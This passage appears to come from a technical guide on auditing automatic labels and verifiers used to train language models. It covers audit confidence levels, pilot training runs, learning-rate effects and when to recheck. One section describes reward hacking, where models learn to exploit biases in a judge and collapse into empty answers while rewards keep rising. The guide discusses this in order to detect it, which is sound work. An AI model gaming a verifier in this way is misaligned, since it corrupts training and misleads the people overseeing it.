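Errors are often concentrated enough that a small repair removes many of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a collection of short programming problems whose unit tests accepted some faulty programs. Running 16 programs per problem was enough to predict where the tests would go wrong, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. For wrong answer keys, the only remedy they found that worked was checking the keys again.

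The team then audits the repaired pipeline on new items, because the old ones have become tuning data. The old items are still useful as a quick test that the repair hasn't broken anything. If a repair affects only the scanned documents, a program can confirm that all the other labels are unchanged. The earlier results for web pages and papers still hold, so the experts need to check only 200 new scanned documents, for $2,000, instead of 600 items across all three sources, for $6,000.

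Each new audit gives a bad pipeline another chance to pass. With four audits at 95% confidence, a pipeline that is exactly 90% accurate each time has up to a 10% chance of passing at least one. The team can limit this risk by fixing the maximum number of audits beforehand and dividing the allowed risk among them. For four audits, each interval needs 98.75% confidence, which lowers the maximum number of errors in a sample of 300 only from 19 to 17.

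Some pipelines aren't worth repairing. If the model has no access to the information that experts use, better prompts won't supply it. The team should also stop repairing a pipeline when it has used its planned number of audits, or when another round would cost more than the pipeline can still save. For a few thousand items, the cost can exceed the remaining savings after one or two rounds. Labels from a rejected pipeline may still be useful for training a model before it trains on expert labels.

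### Why a small training run is also necessary

An audit predicts only roughly how well a model will do after training on the labels, because it counts every error equally, whether or not the model can learn or exploit it. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with language-model judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it was before, and training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Between those figures, accuracy is a poor guide to whether training will help or harm the model. Above them, more accuracy may not help much. Training with the verifier xVerify raised the model's score by only 0.8 points more than training with a widely used rule-based checker, although xVerify was far more accurate. In another comparison, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better models.

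A pilot run trains a small model on the automatic labels and tests it on expert-labelled items. The runs used to decide how to spend the expert labels can also serve as the pilot, if the team repeats them with the final pipeline. The pilot needs a comparison with random labels, because a higher score doesn't prove that the labels taught the model anything. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. The gains largely disappeared on a newer test, so a team should also use test items more recent than the model.

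Small runs can also rank datasets wrongly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 versions of pretraining data that differed in their filters, mixtures and treatment of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate, the size of each training step, reversed the order of two of them. The effect of one training step shows why:

change in test loss ≈ −s × A + s² × B / 2,

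where s is the learning rate, A measures how closely the training data pull the model in the direction that helps on the test, and B measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. A lower loss is better. When s is tiny, the first term dominates and the ranking reflects the data. When s is larger, the second term can reverse it.

Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small model with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They compared the rankings from small models with those from a larger model whose settings were tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. The larger models had at most a billion parameters, and every run passed through the data only once, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning on a small labelled set. A cautious team can run its pilot at two or three learning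 rates and treat the result as inconclusive if the better pipeline changes with the learning rate.

A pilot for a verifier has to run long enough for the model to find loopholes. In studies that Gupta and Joshi cover, models began to exploit biases planted in a judge after 68 to 478 training steps, so a run of 100 steps would miss most of that range. Results also vary between runs. With one judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers. At that rate, a single pilot run has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and four runs have a 6% chance of all missing it. Experts should mark some of the model's answers at regular intervals during the pilot. If the rewards rise while the experts' marks stay flat or fall, the model has found something that the verifier wrongly accepts.

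The team needs both checks, because each can miss problems that the other finds. If the pilot's test contains no questions about dangerous documents, the pilot won't reveal that a filter missed a few thousand of them.

### When to check again

An audit describes one pipeline applied to one collection of items. The team should check again after any of these changes:

- **New data sources.** A new website, hospital or language can bring kinds of item that the rules have never met. A change in the share of flagged items is a free warning sign. If a labeller that normally flags 5% of pages flags 9% of a new batch, the team should look before it trains.
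- **Changed rules.** This includes edits to prompts, thresholds and definitions, larger batches, and a new version of the labelling model. The corpus project called a dated version of GPT-5, which guards against an unannounced change of model.
- **A model whose answers drift during training.** A verifier that works on the model's early answers may fail on later ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one that judges answers without a key. It caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. At that point J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, could be no higher than 0.17. The evidence for verifiers that do have a key is thinner, but measuring the errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend, costs little compared with a failed run.

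Some of these rechecks can be smaller than a full audit. Suppose the pipeline was 95% accurate when it passed, and experts check 100 new items after each change. If the team orders a full audit whenever the experts find more than 10 errors, it will order one about 1% of the time when accuracy is still 95%. It will catch a drop to 85% about 90% of the time, but a drop to 90% only 42% of the time. If a drop to 90% would break the limit, the recheck needs several hundred items.
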